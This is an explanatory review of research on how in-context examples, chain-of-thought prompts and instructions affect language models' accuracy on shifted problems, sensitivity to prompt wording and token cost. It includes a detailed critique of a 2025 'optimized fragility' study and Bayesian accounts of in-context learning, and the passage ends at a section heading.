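# How In-Context Examples and Instructions Affect the Robustness and Efficiency of Language Models

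## In-context guides and how their effects are measured

A large language model is a program that estimates which text is likely to follow a given text. The given text, called the prompt, is everything that a user or the software around the model supplies before the model starts to write. Both the prompt and the answer consist of tokens, which OpenAI describes as the small units that its models process and generate. A token is often a word or a piece of one. An in-context guide is anything in the prompt that steers how the model does a task, such as an instruction, a set of solved problems, or a file of rules for a programming project. A guide doesn't change the numbers inside the model that were set during training, so it has no effect on the answer to the next prompt unless someone includes it again.

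People write guides because guides often help. But some suspect that a guide may make a model faster and more predictable on the kind of problems it covers while making it worse on problems that depart from the pattern. This claim is called "optimized fragility", and testing it requires a few definitions and a careful choice of comparisons.

### Four ways to ask one question

An instruction states in ordinary language what to do or how to do it. An example, also called a demonstration, exemplar or shot, is a question together with its answer. A "zero-shot" prompt has no examples, and a "few-shot" prompt has a handful. A worked example also includes the steps that lead from the question to the answer. These steps form a chain of thought, which *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines as a series of intermediate reasoning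 steps in natural language that lead to the final output. The term also covers the steps a model writes before it answers.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) presents one arithmetic problem to GPT-3 in four ways. A juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The model must work out how many golf balls are blue. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a related model, text-davinci-002, on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. For the two rows with examples, that accuracy was measured with eight examples in the prompt.

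| Prompt | What accompanied the juggler question | Answer | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Only a cue for the number: "The answer (arabic numerals) is" | 8 (wrong) | 10.4% |
| Instruction | "Let's think step by step" | 4 (right) | 40.7% |
| Question-and-answer example | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3; the answer is 11 | 8 (wrong) | 15.6% |
| Worked example | The same tennis problem, with 5 + 6 = 11 written out first | 4 (right) | 48.7% |

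Most of the gain came with the written steps. When Wei and colleagues prompted models to write a row of dots as long as the required equation, accuracy was about the same as with plain question-and-answer examples, so extra tokens alone do not explain the gain.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that few-shot prompting raised GPT-3's score on TriviaQA from 64.3% to 71.2%. Two years later, Wei and colleagues found that worked examples more than doubled the GSM8K accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models they tested. Kojima and colleagues nearly quadrupled text-davinci-002's GSM8K score with a step-by-step instruction that needs no examples.

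Doubts about in-context examples date from the method's introduction. Brown and colleagues credited the zero-shot setting, which provides no examples, with "potential for robustness, and avoidance of spurious correlations". Spurious correlations are patterns that hold by chance in the cases shown but fail elsewhere. They also called zero-shot the most challenging setting, because without examples even a human may be unsure what form the answer should take.

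The 2022 comparison is of limited use for judging current systems because its bare prompt asked for the number at once, leaving the model no room to work anything out. Developers now train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), to write a long chain of thought before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for one. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) measured the difference on Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose thinking mode users can switch on or off. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, its responses averaged 1,664 tokens with thinking off, while the reasoning alone averaged 8,003 tokens with thinking on. Such a model already reasons step by step when given a bare question, so a guide has to improve on that.

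### Two kinds of robustness

Robustness is how well accuracy holds when something changes, such as the problem. A shifted problem differs from the examples, or from a well-known original, in a way that changes the solution or its difficulty. Suppose the prompt contains the worked tennis-ball example, where the solver multiplies and then adds. A problem in which Roger gives away one of his new cans is shifted, because a model that copies those steps will get it wrong.

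The wording of the prompt may also change. For example, one user might write "Answer:" where another writes "A:", or put the question on a new line. The problem and its solution stay the same, so ideally the accuracy does too. A guide could well improve one kind of robustness and damage the other. Examples might establish the form of the answer so firmly that small changes of wording stop mattering, but still lead the model to use the wrong procedure on a shifted problem.

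For rewording, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, supply the standard measure. Take one model, one task and a set of equivalent prompt formats, and record the accuracy under each format. Then:

spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

If three wordings of a prompt give accuracies of 84%, 81% and 62%, the worst-case accuracy is the lowest, 62%, and the spread between highest and lowest is 22 points. Real spreads can be much larger, and Sclar and colleagues found spreads of up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. They kept the choice and order of the examples fixed while they varied the format, so that a difference in accuracy could not come from different examples.

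Spread should be reported with the worst-case score, because a model that scores 30% under every wording has a spread of zero but is of little use. Spread also depends on how many wordings the experimenter tries, since adding a wording can widen the range but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues therefore treat the spread over their ten sampled formats as a lower bound. Two guides can be compared on spread only if they were tested with the same number of wordings, and preferably the same ones.

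Some apparent fragility in reasoning comes from the scoring. Kojima and colleagues report that text-davinci-002, given no examples, scored 12.7% on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA with one answer cue and 54.3% with the cue "The answer is". Guessing would get about half right, so the lower score probably includes many parse failures, which are answers the scoring program marked wrong because it could not read them. A parse failure is a fault if other software has to use the answer, but it is not evidence that the model reasoned badly.

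### What a guide costs

Efficiency is what an answer costs, in tokens, time or money, at a given accuracy. Companies that sell access to models charge separately for tokens in and tokens out:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

A guide of five worked examples at 400 tokens each adds 2,000 input tokens to every call. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, those 2,000 tokens cost as much as 400 output tokens, so the guide saves money only when it shortens the answer by more than 400 tokens. That ratio is realistic. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Pricing* page gives $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. At the OpenAI rates, the five examples cost 1.6 cents per call.

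Caching greatly lowers the threshold. A provider can store the processed opening of a prompt and reuse it in later calls at a reduced rate. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges 5% of the normal input price for cached tokens, so the same guide breaks even at 20 saved output tokens. The first call costs more than usual because storing the text carries a surcharge. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store the text for five minutes, then 5% of the input price for each reuse on Opus 5.5. At these rates, the first call must save 500 output tokens and each later call 20, which averages 68 per call over ten calls in quick succession.

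Whether a model can save that much depends on how much it normally writes. In tests by Rodionov and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B used an average of 28,771 reasoning tokens per problem on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems; 400 tokens is 1.4% of that. When GPT-3 answered with a single number, it had no reasoning tokens to save. Worked examples increased the number of tokens that models of that generation processed, because they lengthened the prompt and led the model to write out steps, and the only benefit was higher accuracy. The first half of the suspicion, that guides make models cheaper to run, therefore also needs to be measured.

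### What would count as a trade-off

A trade-off exists if, with the same model and the same problems, the guide makes the model more efficient but less accurate on shifted problems than it is with no guide, and if that loss of accuracy is larger than any loss on familiar problems. The comparison with no guide is essential because shifted problems are often harder to begin with, which may be the only reason a guided model does worse on them than on familiar ones.

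The comparison with familiar problems separates a loss tied to the shift from a general loss of accuracy. Economists call the calculation a difference-in-differences. Write G for accuracy with the guide and N for accuracy with no guide:

D = (G on shifted − N on shifted) − (G on familiar − N on familiar)

The first bracket is the guide's effect on shifted problems, and the second is its effect on familiar ones. A negative D means that the guide's effect was worse on the shifted problems than on the familiar ones. Some invented figures show why D is not enough on its own.

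| Invented case | Familiar, no guide → guide | Shifted, no guide → guide | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad guide | 90% → 80% | 70% → 60% | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| A guide that transfers in part | 80% → 95% | 60% → 65% | 5 − 15 = −10 |
| A brittle guide | 90% → 92% | 70% → 60% | −10 − 2 = −12 |

The bad guide lowers accuracy by ten points on both kinds of problem, which is a reason to drop it but not evidence of a trade-off. The guide that transfers in part has a clearly negative D but is still worth keeping, because it helps on both kinds of problem. An experimenter who ran only the guided prompts would see accuracy fall from 95% to 65% and might blame the guide, although accuracy falls by 20 points even without it. Only the brittle guide meets the definition of a trade-off, provided that it also improves efficiency.

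D is also noisy, since it combines four measured accuracies. With 200 problems in each group and accuracies around 70%, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, and D has one of about 6.5 if the errors are independent. A D of −12 would then fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. Using more problems, or running the same problems with and without the guide, usually reduces the error.

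### Why the comparison needs an unrelated text

A guide also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant essays between the facts and the question in short problems. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, word for word, but its accuracy had dropped by 24.2%. Blank space used as filler also lowered accuracy, though by less. Results were more mixed for the closed models of the time. With 7,500 tokens of blank space, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 7 points for GPT-4o and rose by 7.7 for Gemini 2.0.

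Irrelevant text in the prompt can shorten a reasoning model's output and lower its accuracy, which complicates the test for a trade-off. When Rodionov and colleagues placed long passages of Shakespeare before olympiad problems, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876 and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. An experimenter who looked only at the output would see the pattern expected from a trade-off, even though the added text had nothing to do with the task. The effect varied by model (Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost 2.5 points). In a closer look at 30 of the problems with Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, the loss was mostly on those of medium and high difficulty. If the shifted problems are the harder ones, the length a guide adds to the prompt can therefore push D below zero whatever the guide contains.

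Token savings need the same scrutiny. A few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MATH-500 by 18%, or roughly 1,400 tokens, which is more than three times what the five-example guide must save. Shorter reasoning is not necessarily worse. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared ten reasoning models and found that, among several attempts at the same question, the shorter ones tended to be more accurate. But this correlation does not establish how accuracy changes when a prompt causes the shortening, so accuracy has to be measured each time.

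The remedy is a third version of the prompt that replaces the guide with an unrelated text of the same token length in the same position. Using this version's accuracy in place of N in the formula removes the part of the effect that any text of that length would have had. The choice of text matters because almost any guide would look helpful against a control that sharply lowers accuracy, as blank space can. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space.

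The content of the filler can also matter. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded an orthography test with Korean prose, English translations, symbols or lists, and some models lost far more accuracy with the English text than with the other fillers. Ordinary prose in the language of the task is the safer choice, and two or three different passages are better than one. Sometimes length needs no correction. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), irrelevant text that lengthened each item from about 136 tokens to 326 made no substantial difference to performance.

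## A direct test of the trade-off

Gomez Wannaz (2025), in *ICL Optimized Fragility*, named the suspected trade-off and tested it directly. ICL stands for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. In the tests, several guides made one small model much faster, and some of them probably made it worse at three particular riddles. These results are too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that guides of any kind make a model faster and more reliable on factual questions but less able to handle problems that call for flexibility.

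The model was GPT-OSS:20b, a reasoning model with about 21 billion parameters that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. Gomez Wannaz ran it in six configurations, one with no guide and five with the following guides:

- simple question-and-answer examples
- chain-of-thought examples (worked examples)
- random examples, whose answers had no logical relation to the questions
- irrelevant text followed by examples
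- a guide written in a symbolic language from the author's earlier work

Each configuration answered 14 questions in Spanish, ten times each, for a total of 840 runs. Ten questions were general, including ones about the price of four eggs, Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon and the death of Medusa, and two creative tasks (a story about a robot in the desert and an invented word). Three others were altered riddles, and one was a geometry problem.

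None of the guides covered the topics of the questions, so the experiment tests whether a guide changes how a model works on problems unrelated to it.

### The altered riddles

In the traditional riddle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. He can't leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage, so he has to make several trips and bring the goat back on one of them. In the altered version, the boat has three separate, secure compartments, so he can take everything across in one trip.

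The doors riddle alters the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a player picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three. In the altered version, the host opens no door and asks whether the player would rather have door 2. Switching doesn't improve the player's odds because the player has learned nothing about where the prize is.

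In the third riddle, a robot with eight arms picks up five objects, each with one arm, and then shakes its own hand. The English text in the paper doesn't include a question. Presumably it is how many arms remain free, and the answer is one. This riddle has no famous original, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a miscount than a memorized solution.

Gomez Wannaz adapted the riddles from earlier work by Williams and Huckle. The three-compartment boat also appears in *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024), a study of prompting methods. Anyone repeating the test on newer models would need fresh riddles, since the altered versions may be in those models' training data.

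### Times and scores

An answer scored 2 if it was completely correct, 1 if it was mostly correct but contained errors or invented details, and 0 if it was wrong. The accuracies below count only the answers that scored 2.

| Configuration | General questions, mean time | General questions, accuracy | Riddles, mean time | Riddles, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 32.0 s | 88% | 66.2 s | 43% |
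| Simple examples | 13.3 s | 98% | 15.2 s | 16% |
| Chain-of-thought examples | 24.6 s | 95% | 39.7 s | 43% |
| Random examples | 24.9 s | 93% | 46.4 s | 10% |
| Irrelevant text, then examples | 15.5 s | 99% | 25.4 s | 30% |
| Symbolic language | 18.9 s | 91% | 21.2 s | 10% |

The simple examples saved time, raised accuracy on the general questions by 10 points and lowered it on the riddles by 27, so D is about −37. This looks like the trade-off defined earlier, but the general questions are a poor stand-in for familiar problems. The experiment had no unaltered riddles, so we can't tell whether the examples lowered accuracy because the riddles were altered or because riddles take more thought than the general questions.

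The gain on the general questions came almost entirely from the Medusa question. With no guide, the model answered it fully correctly in only one of ten runs. It got 87 of its other 90 general answers right (97%), which left little room for improvement, and with random examples it also got 87 of those 90 right. Eleven of the unguided model's twelve failures were partially correct, and its answers were longer than in any guided configuration. A longer answer gives a model more chances to include a wrong detail, so the guides may have raised the score mainly by making the answers shorter.

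The evidence that guides make the model more predictable is weaker than it looks. Gomez Wannaz relies on the standard deviation of the response times, which on the riddles was 33 seconds with no guide, 36 with random examples and between 5 and 27 with the other guides. But shorter times tend to vary by fewer seconds simply because they are shorter. As a share of the mean time, the standard deviation was 50% with no guide, 35% with simple examples and between 53% and 77% with the other four guides, so those four made the model faster on the riddles but not more consistent.

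### What the statistics test

Gomez Wannaz ran an analysis of variance on response times for the general questions and for the riddles, and found p < 0.001 for both. This method compares the differences between group averages with the variation inside each group. A large ratio of the first to the second is evidence that at least one group's average differs from the others. The paper cites the results as evidence that the fragility is real, but they concern only speed. It reports no significance test for accuracy.

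The reported statistics also contain errors. For the general questions, the paper reports F(5, 834) = 12.88. The 834 degrees of freedom would be right for all 840 runs, but only 600 of those were general questions, so the number should be 594. This looks like a clerical error, because the published means and standard deviations do give 12.88 with 594. For the riddles, the published means and standard deviations give an F of about 18, but the paper reports 5.33. Either value is significant, and the difference in speed on these questions is too large to doubt.

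Two sets of riddle counts don't add up to 30. For the model with no guide, the paper lists 13 correct, 4 partially correct and 3 incorrect answers, a total of 20. For irrelevant text followed by examples, it lists 3, 17 and 4, a total of 24, although the stated accuracy of 30% would require 9 correct answers. Both sets would total 30 if the first had 13 incorrect answers instead of 3 and the second had 9 correct answers instead of 3. If that guess is right, the accuracies in the table stand, but the ranking depends on how partial answers are scored. With half a point for each, the unguided model scores 15 out of 30 and the model with irrelevant text and examples scores 17.5.

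### Thirty answers to three riddles

An exact test can show how much weight the accuracy figures bear. The unguided model got 13 of 30 riddle answers right, and the model with simple examples got 5 of 30, which makes 18 correct answers in 60 runs. If the guide had no effect, chance alone would decide how those 18 were divided between the two configurations. Fisher's exact test adds up the probabilities of every division at least as uneven as 13 to 5, in either direction:

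p = 2 × [the sum over k from 13 to 18 of C(30, k) × C(30, 18 − k)] ÷ C(60, 18) ≈ 0.047

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but it fails the threshold of 0.01 set by the simplest correction for comparing five guides with the baseline. The random and symbolic guides, with 3 correct answers each, still pass (p ≈ 0.007). Irrelevant text followed by examples, with 9 of 30 correct, is far above the threshold (p ≈ 0.42).

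This analysis treats the 30 answers as separate pieces of evidence, but they are ten attempts at each of three riddles. If each run started afresh, the repeated attempts are legitimate evidence about these three riddles, and the random and symbolic guides probably did harm on them. For a claim about altered riddles in general, the sample is only three. Even if a guide lowered accuracy on all three, that would be weak evidence, because a guide with no consistent effect would move all three in the same direction a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.25). Only testing more riddles would lower that probability, and larger tests on shifted problems exist. The reported accuracies also pool the three riddles, so the whole fall from 13 to 5 could have come from one of them.

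The results for the chain-of-thought examples are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that guides create "systematic trade-offs" whatever they contain. The examples cut the mean time on the riddles by 40%, and the model still got 13 of 30 right. They also saved time and raised accuracy on the general questions. These results don't prove that the examples were harmless, because with 30 answers in each condition, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 25 percentage points either way.

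Reduced thinking time also doesn't explain the differences in accuracy across guides. On the riddles, random examples reduced thinking time the least but tied for the lowest accuracy. Irrelevant text followed by examples reduced it twice as much as random examples did, and the model was more accurate.

### What else the configuration file may have changed

Gomez Wannaz supplied each guide through a Modelfile, the configuration file of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. According to the paper, only this file varied. But besides holding examples, a Modelfile can set a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, and can replace the template that arranges the whole prompt.

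Reasoning effort is the setting most likely to affect both speed and accuracy. In GPT-OSS, users can change it by adding "Reasoning: high" or "Reasoning: low" to the prompt, and the default is medium, according to TechRepublic's *Simple Prompting Hack for OpenAI’s New Open-Weight Models*. Ollama's template writes "Reasoning: medium" into the system message unless the user's software sets another level, according to an August 2025 copy that a user posted on OpenAI's model page on Hugging Face. The template puts a Modelfile's system prompt in a separate developer message, under the heading "Instructions". OpenAI's sample code also puts the reasoning level and the instructions in separate messages, and XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, part of a training toolkit's documentation, explains that the developer message serves as an ordinary system prompt.

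So a guide entered as a system prompt would have left the reasoning effort at medium. But it would have added a developer message as well as the examples, because the template leaves that message out when there are no instructions or added tools to put in it. Some of the speed-up could come from having any instructions at all, or just from the added text, since unrelated text can shorten a reasoning model's output. A baseline with a neutral developer message of the same length would have separated these effects from that of the examples.

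Other ways of writing the file would be a bigger problem. A replacement template might have dropped the line that sets the effort. If the examples were included as earlier turns of a conversation, the standard template would have shown the model their answers without any reasoning, which might lead it to reason less. The Modelfiles would show whether either of these happened. *Expanding the Research*, the description of the project's online repository, says they "will be made available" along with the raw data and the model's reasoning logs. No replication of the study appears to have been published as of October 2026.

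### The geometry problem

The last of the 14 questions places a point P inside a square ABCD so that PA = 1, PB = 2 and PC = 3, and asks for the angle APB. Gomez Wannaz describes it as an International Mathematical Olympiad problem that a model can't solve from memory, but gives no year. It is a familiar exercise on rotations, and the problem and its answer could well have been in a model's training data. The solution rotates the square by 90° about B so that C lands on A and P lands on a point Q. Then BQ = BP = 2, so PQ = 2√2 and the angle BPQ is 45°. The rotation also carries PC onto QA, so QA = 3. Since 1² + (2√2)² = 3², the angle APQ is a right angle, and APB is 90° + 45° = 135°.

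Most guides did not save time on this problem. The mean time was 658 seconds with no guide. It was longer with four of the five guides, ranging from 775 seconds with random examples to 1,703 with simple ones, and shorter only with irrelevant text followed by examples (423 seconds). One run of 8,403 seconds raised the mean for simple examples, which would otherwise be about 959 seconds. Median times were also longer with four of the five guides. With ten runs per configuration, the differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.22), so they don't show that guides slow the model down. They also don't support the claim of a general gain in speed on this problem, the hardest in the set.

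Gomez Wannaz reports no accuracy for the problem, but claims in the abstract that complex mathematical reasoning "remains unaffected" and in the conclusion that performance on geometry suffered. Response times on one problem can't establish either claim.

### The A-not-B experiments

The paper compares the failures on the riddles to the A-not-B error in infants. An experimenter hides a toy under box A several times and lets the baby retrieve it, then hides it under box B while the baby watches. Babies younger than about 12 months often keep searching under A. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models of the time, none of them a reasoning model, for the same error.

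They took questions from four benchmarks and reduced each to two options, A and B. In the ordinary condition, the prompt contained between 3 and 25 examples with their answers in the usual mixed order. In the A-not-B condition, the correct answer was A for every example and B for the final question. The table gives accuracy with 25 examples in the ordinary condition, then in the A-not-B condition.

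| Model | MathQA (arithmetic) | CommonsenseQA | Winogrande (cause and effect) | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70b | 28% → 24% | 92% → 90% | 86% → 78% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama3-8b | 36% → 6% | 92% → 62% | 50% → 28% | 96% → 90% |
| Qwen1.5-72b | 50% → 28% | 94% → 92% | 82% → 82% | 92% → 94% |
| Qwen1.5-7b | 86% → 92% | 98% → 96% | 98% → 96% | 96% → 94% |

The paper's headline figure, a relative drop of 83.3%, comes from Llama3-8b, which fell from 36% to 6% on arithmetic, or 30 percentage points. With three examples, the same model fell from 62% to 22%. The smaller models lost more on average, and losses tended to grow with the number of examples. Han and colleagues also tried a version with five options and 80 examples, none with E as the answer. When the correct answer to the final question was E, both Llama3 models still did worse than with an even mix of answers in the examples.

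On arithmetic, both Llama3 models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, even in the ordinary condition, possibly because of parse failures or a preference for one letter. Letter preference certainly affected Qwen1.5-7b, whose arithmetic accuracy rose when the examples pointed to A and the answer was B, but generally fell when the examples pointed to B and the answer was A. Han and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the model. The sample may also have been smaller than the 100 questions per task that they describe, because every accuracy in their main table is an even number, which is very unlikely with 100 questions but expected with 50. Even with 50 questions, a fall from 18 correct answers to 3 is far too large to be chance.

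The meaning of the fall is less clear. With no examples and a request to explain its reasoning, Llama3-8b got 48% of the arithmetic questions right, about what guessing would give. If it was guessing, choosing A after seeing 25 answers in a row marked A would be sensible. But guessing can't fully explain the fall, because the same model dropped from 92% to 62% on commonsense questions that it could usually answer. Asking for explanations reduced the effect but did not remove it, raising Llama3-8b's accuracy on arithmetic with 25 misleading examples from 6% to 18%. The paper's comparison with people offers little help because it involved only four mathematics students.

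These experiments compare sets of examples without measuring time or tokens, so they can't show a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. They do show that a run of identical answers can mislead a model, which is a reason to vary the position of the correct answer across examples. The same mechanism can't explain the losses in the 2025 study, because its riddles had no lettered options and its guides were unrelated to the riddles. If the model gave the traditional solution to the farmer's riddle, it was repeating something from its training.

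The A-not-B results are also old. Han and colleagues included one example of Gemini being misled, dated September 2024, but ran no large test on closed models. Retests on current reasoning models are hard to find, and a model that works through the final question before choosing a letter may be much less likely to copy the earlier letters.

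## Theoretical accounts of how examples steer a model

The most widely studied theory of in-context learning treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about which task the prompt presents. This explains how a few examples can raise accuracy, and how correct examples can still lead a model to overlook an unusual detail in the question that follows.

### Examples as evidence about the task

Texts of the same kind tend to follow a pattern, as when a short biography gives a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the rest of a document better if it can tell early on what kind of document it is, so training favours this ability. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that in-context learning relies on the same ability. One prompt in the paper gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein (German)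 and Mahatma Gandhi (Indian), then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. The examples fit the biography pattern, and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

In this account, a model's prediction is a weighted average over the tasks in its training data:

p(output | prompt) = sum over tasks t of p(output | t, prompt) × p(t | prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability of an output given the prompt. On the right, p(output | t, prompt) is the probability that the output would have if the task were certainly t, and p(t | prompt) is the weight on t, which is how probable that task is in light of the whole prompt. Xie and colleagues call t a concept and write an integral instead of a sum, because concepts can vary continuously. The weights follow from Bayes' rule:

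p(t | prompt) = p(t) × p(prompt | t) ÷ p(prompt)

Here p(t) is how common task t was in training, p(prompt | t) is how likely that task was to produce this prompt, and p(prompt) is a constant that makes the weights add up to one. A task gains weight when it makes the examples likely. Any model that had learned the probabilities of its training text perfectly would give the same predictions as the formula, even if it didn't do this calculation explicitly.

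Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows, the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly and that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each step. The examples and the final question must all come from a single task that appeared in training. Each example must also carry enough evidence about the task to outweigh the misleading jumps between examples, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which would rarely occur in a biography. Later theorists relaxed some of these assumptions, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023).

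To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five tasks and trained small models on it, including transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with 29 to 115 million parameters. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. More examples did not improve accuracy when they trained a transformer on only one task, and in-context learning failed when they prompted a transformer with examples of five new tasks.

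### A riddle with two readings

Suppose a model has learned two tasks, the usual river riddle and the altered version in which the boat has secure compartments, and that they start out equally likely. The prompt contains three correctly solved examples of the usual kind, each four times likelier under the usual task than under the altered one. The final question mentions the compartments, and this wording is ten times likelier under the altered task. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply as odds:

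odds of usual to altered = starting odds × factor from the question × (factor from each example)ⁿ

where n is the number of examples. Without examples, the odds are 1 × 1/10 = 0.1, so the usual reading has a probability of 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. With three examples, the odds are 1 × 1/10 × 4³ = 6.4, and the probability is 6.4 ÷ 7.4, or about 86%.

The next table compares this with a final question that really is the usual riddle, assuming its wording favours the usual task by ten to one.

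| Examples of the usual riddle | Probability of the right reading, usual question | Probability of the right reading, altered question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% |
| 1 | 98% | 71% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 38% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 14% |

In both columns, each example multiplies the odds by four, while the detail in the question counts only once, so a few examples can determine which task the model infers even when the question contradicts them. If accuracy matched these probabilities, the three examples would raise it by 9 points on the usual riddle and lower it by 77 on the altered one. D would be −86, far below the value for the brittle guide defined earlier.

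By the same calculation, examples help when the question belongs to the same task as they do and the model would otherwise be unsure which task it faces. They make the wrong reading more likely than the right one when the question belongs to a different task and their combined evidence outweighs the question's. If the tasks start out equally likely, each example favours the wrong task by a factor r and the question favours the right one by a factor c, then n examples have this effect when rⁿ > c, which here takes two examples. If the compartments had favoured the altered reading by a thousand to one, the usual reading would have only a 6% chance after three examples.

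The factor of four needs justification because the examples contain correct answers. If the second task were "solve whatever riddle appears" instead of the altered riddle, correct solutions to ordinary riddles would fit it too. They would favour the usual task only to the extent that it produces ordinary riddles more often. If both tasks produced them equally often, the factor would be 1 and the examples would change nothing. The harm depends on the model having learned narrow tasks that compete with each other.

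The calculation also treats the examples as independent evidence. If they were all the same riddle with different animals, the combined evidence would be weaker than a factor of 64. The calculation also assumes that the examples and the question share one task. This is often true in ordinary documents, and relying on the examples is sensible when it is. The altered riddle violates this assumption, so Xie and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover it.

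If one of the three examples is instead an altered riddle that favours the altered task by four to one, the odds of the usual reading fall to 4 × 4 × 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.4, and its probability drops from 86% to 29%.

### Identifying and ambiguous examples

Correct examples can also leave the task open. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both a list of capitals and a list of largest cities, so the right continuation for the USA could be Washington or New York. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" fits only the largest cities. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, use this contrast to explain their main result, a limit on the error for a prompt that did not occur in training:

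loss on the new prompt ≤ O(κ^(L²)) × largest loss on the training prompts

The loss is the difference between the model's output and that of an ideal model for the task. The number κ, which is greater than 1, measures how far the new prompt lies from the training prompts. The loss has a fastest rate of change along the straight path from the new prompt to each training prompt, and L is the smallest of these rates. The O( ) notation gives the rate of growth and leaves out constants. If the examples identify the task, a small change to the prompt makes little difference, so L is small. L is large when the examples are ambiguous, because swapping one may change which task is most likely.

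The proof assumes that an ideal model of the same type exists, that L is finite, and that padding can make prompts of different lengths comparable. It assumes less about the training data than Xie and colleagues' proof, but it gives only an upper limit on error. When L is large, that limit rules out little error, but this does not prove that ambiguous examples cause errors.

Tong and colleagues tested the idea on two Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. The models had to name the sport associated with a country in one task and the person associated with a company in the other. For each task, the researchers wrote ten identifying examples, such as a country with its distinctive national sport, and ten ambiguous ones that several rules could explain. The test questions came from the same list in both conditions.

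| Task and model | Ambiguous: 2 → 4 → 8 examples | Identifying: 2 → 4 → 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sports, 30B | 12% → 15% → 16% | 18% → 41% → 56% |
| Sports, 235B | 27% → 27% → 20% | 42% → 54% → 60% |
| People, 30B | 74% → 78% → 82% | 91% → 95% → 99% |
| People, 235B | 71% → 71% → 65% | 94% → 93% → 85% |

Identifying examples gave higher accuracy than ambiguous ones in every comparison. The gap widened with more examples only for sports, though Tong and colleagues write that it generally widened. For people, it stayed at about 17 points on the smaller model and shrank slightly on the larger one, whose accuracy fell even with identifying examples. The theory doesn't predict that fall. The experiment had no condition without examples, so it can't show whether the ambiguous ones lowered accuracy or just raised it less.

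For worked examples, the same analysis gives a limit that adds up the loss at each step. Writing out the steps should help if the model already does each step well and the examples make clear what each step is. Tong and colleagues tried two ways of splitting up seven-digit additions on Llama-3.2-3B, which they had first trained on six-digit ones. In the first, the model set aside the last digits, added the remaining six-digit numbers, multiplied by ten and added the last digits back. This greatly improved accuracy. The second method split off the millions. It did worse than using no steps, and its accuracy fell further as they added examples. But they had also trained the model on the steps of the first method and not on those of the second. The result supports the claim that familiar steps help, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the difficulty of the steps and how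 much from practice with their format.

Instructions are one more factor in the odds. Tong and colleagues prove that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor, the influence of an instruction shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, even if the instruction is wrong. The exception is a prompt in which every example carries a different wrong instruction. The proof assumes that different tasks produce distinguishable data and that a small change in the instruction has a limited effect.

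This helps when the examples are right and the instruction is wrong, but it does harm in the reverse case. Suppose adding "read the question exactly as written" to the riddle prompt favours the altered reading by another ten to one. With three examples, the instruction lowers the probability of the usual reading from 86% to 39%, but with five examples the probability is back up to 91%.

### Functions the model never saw in training

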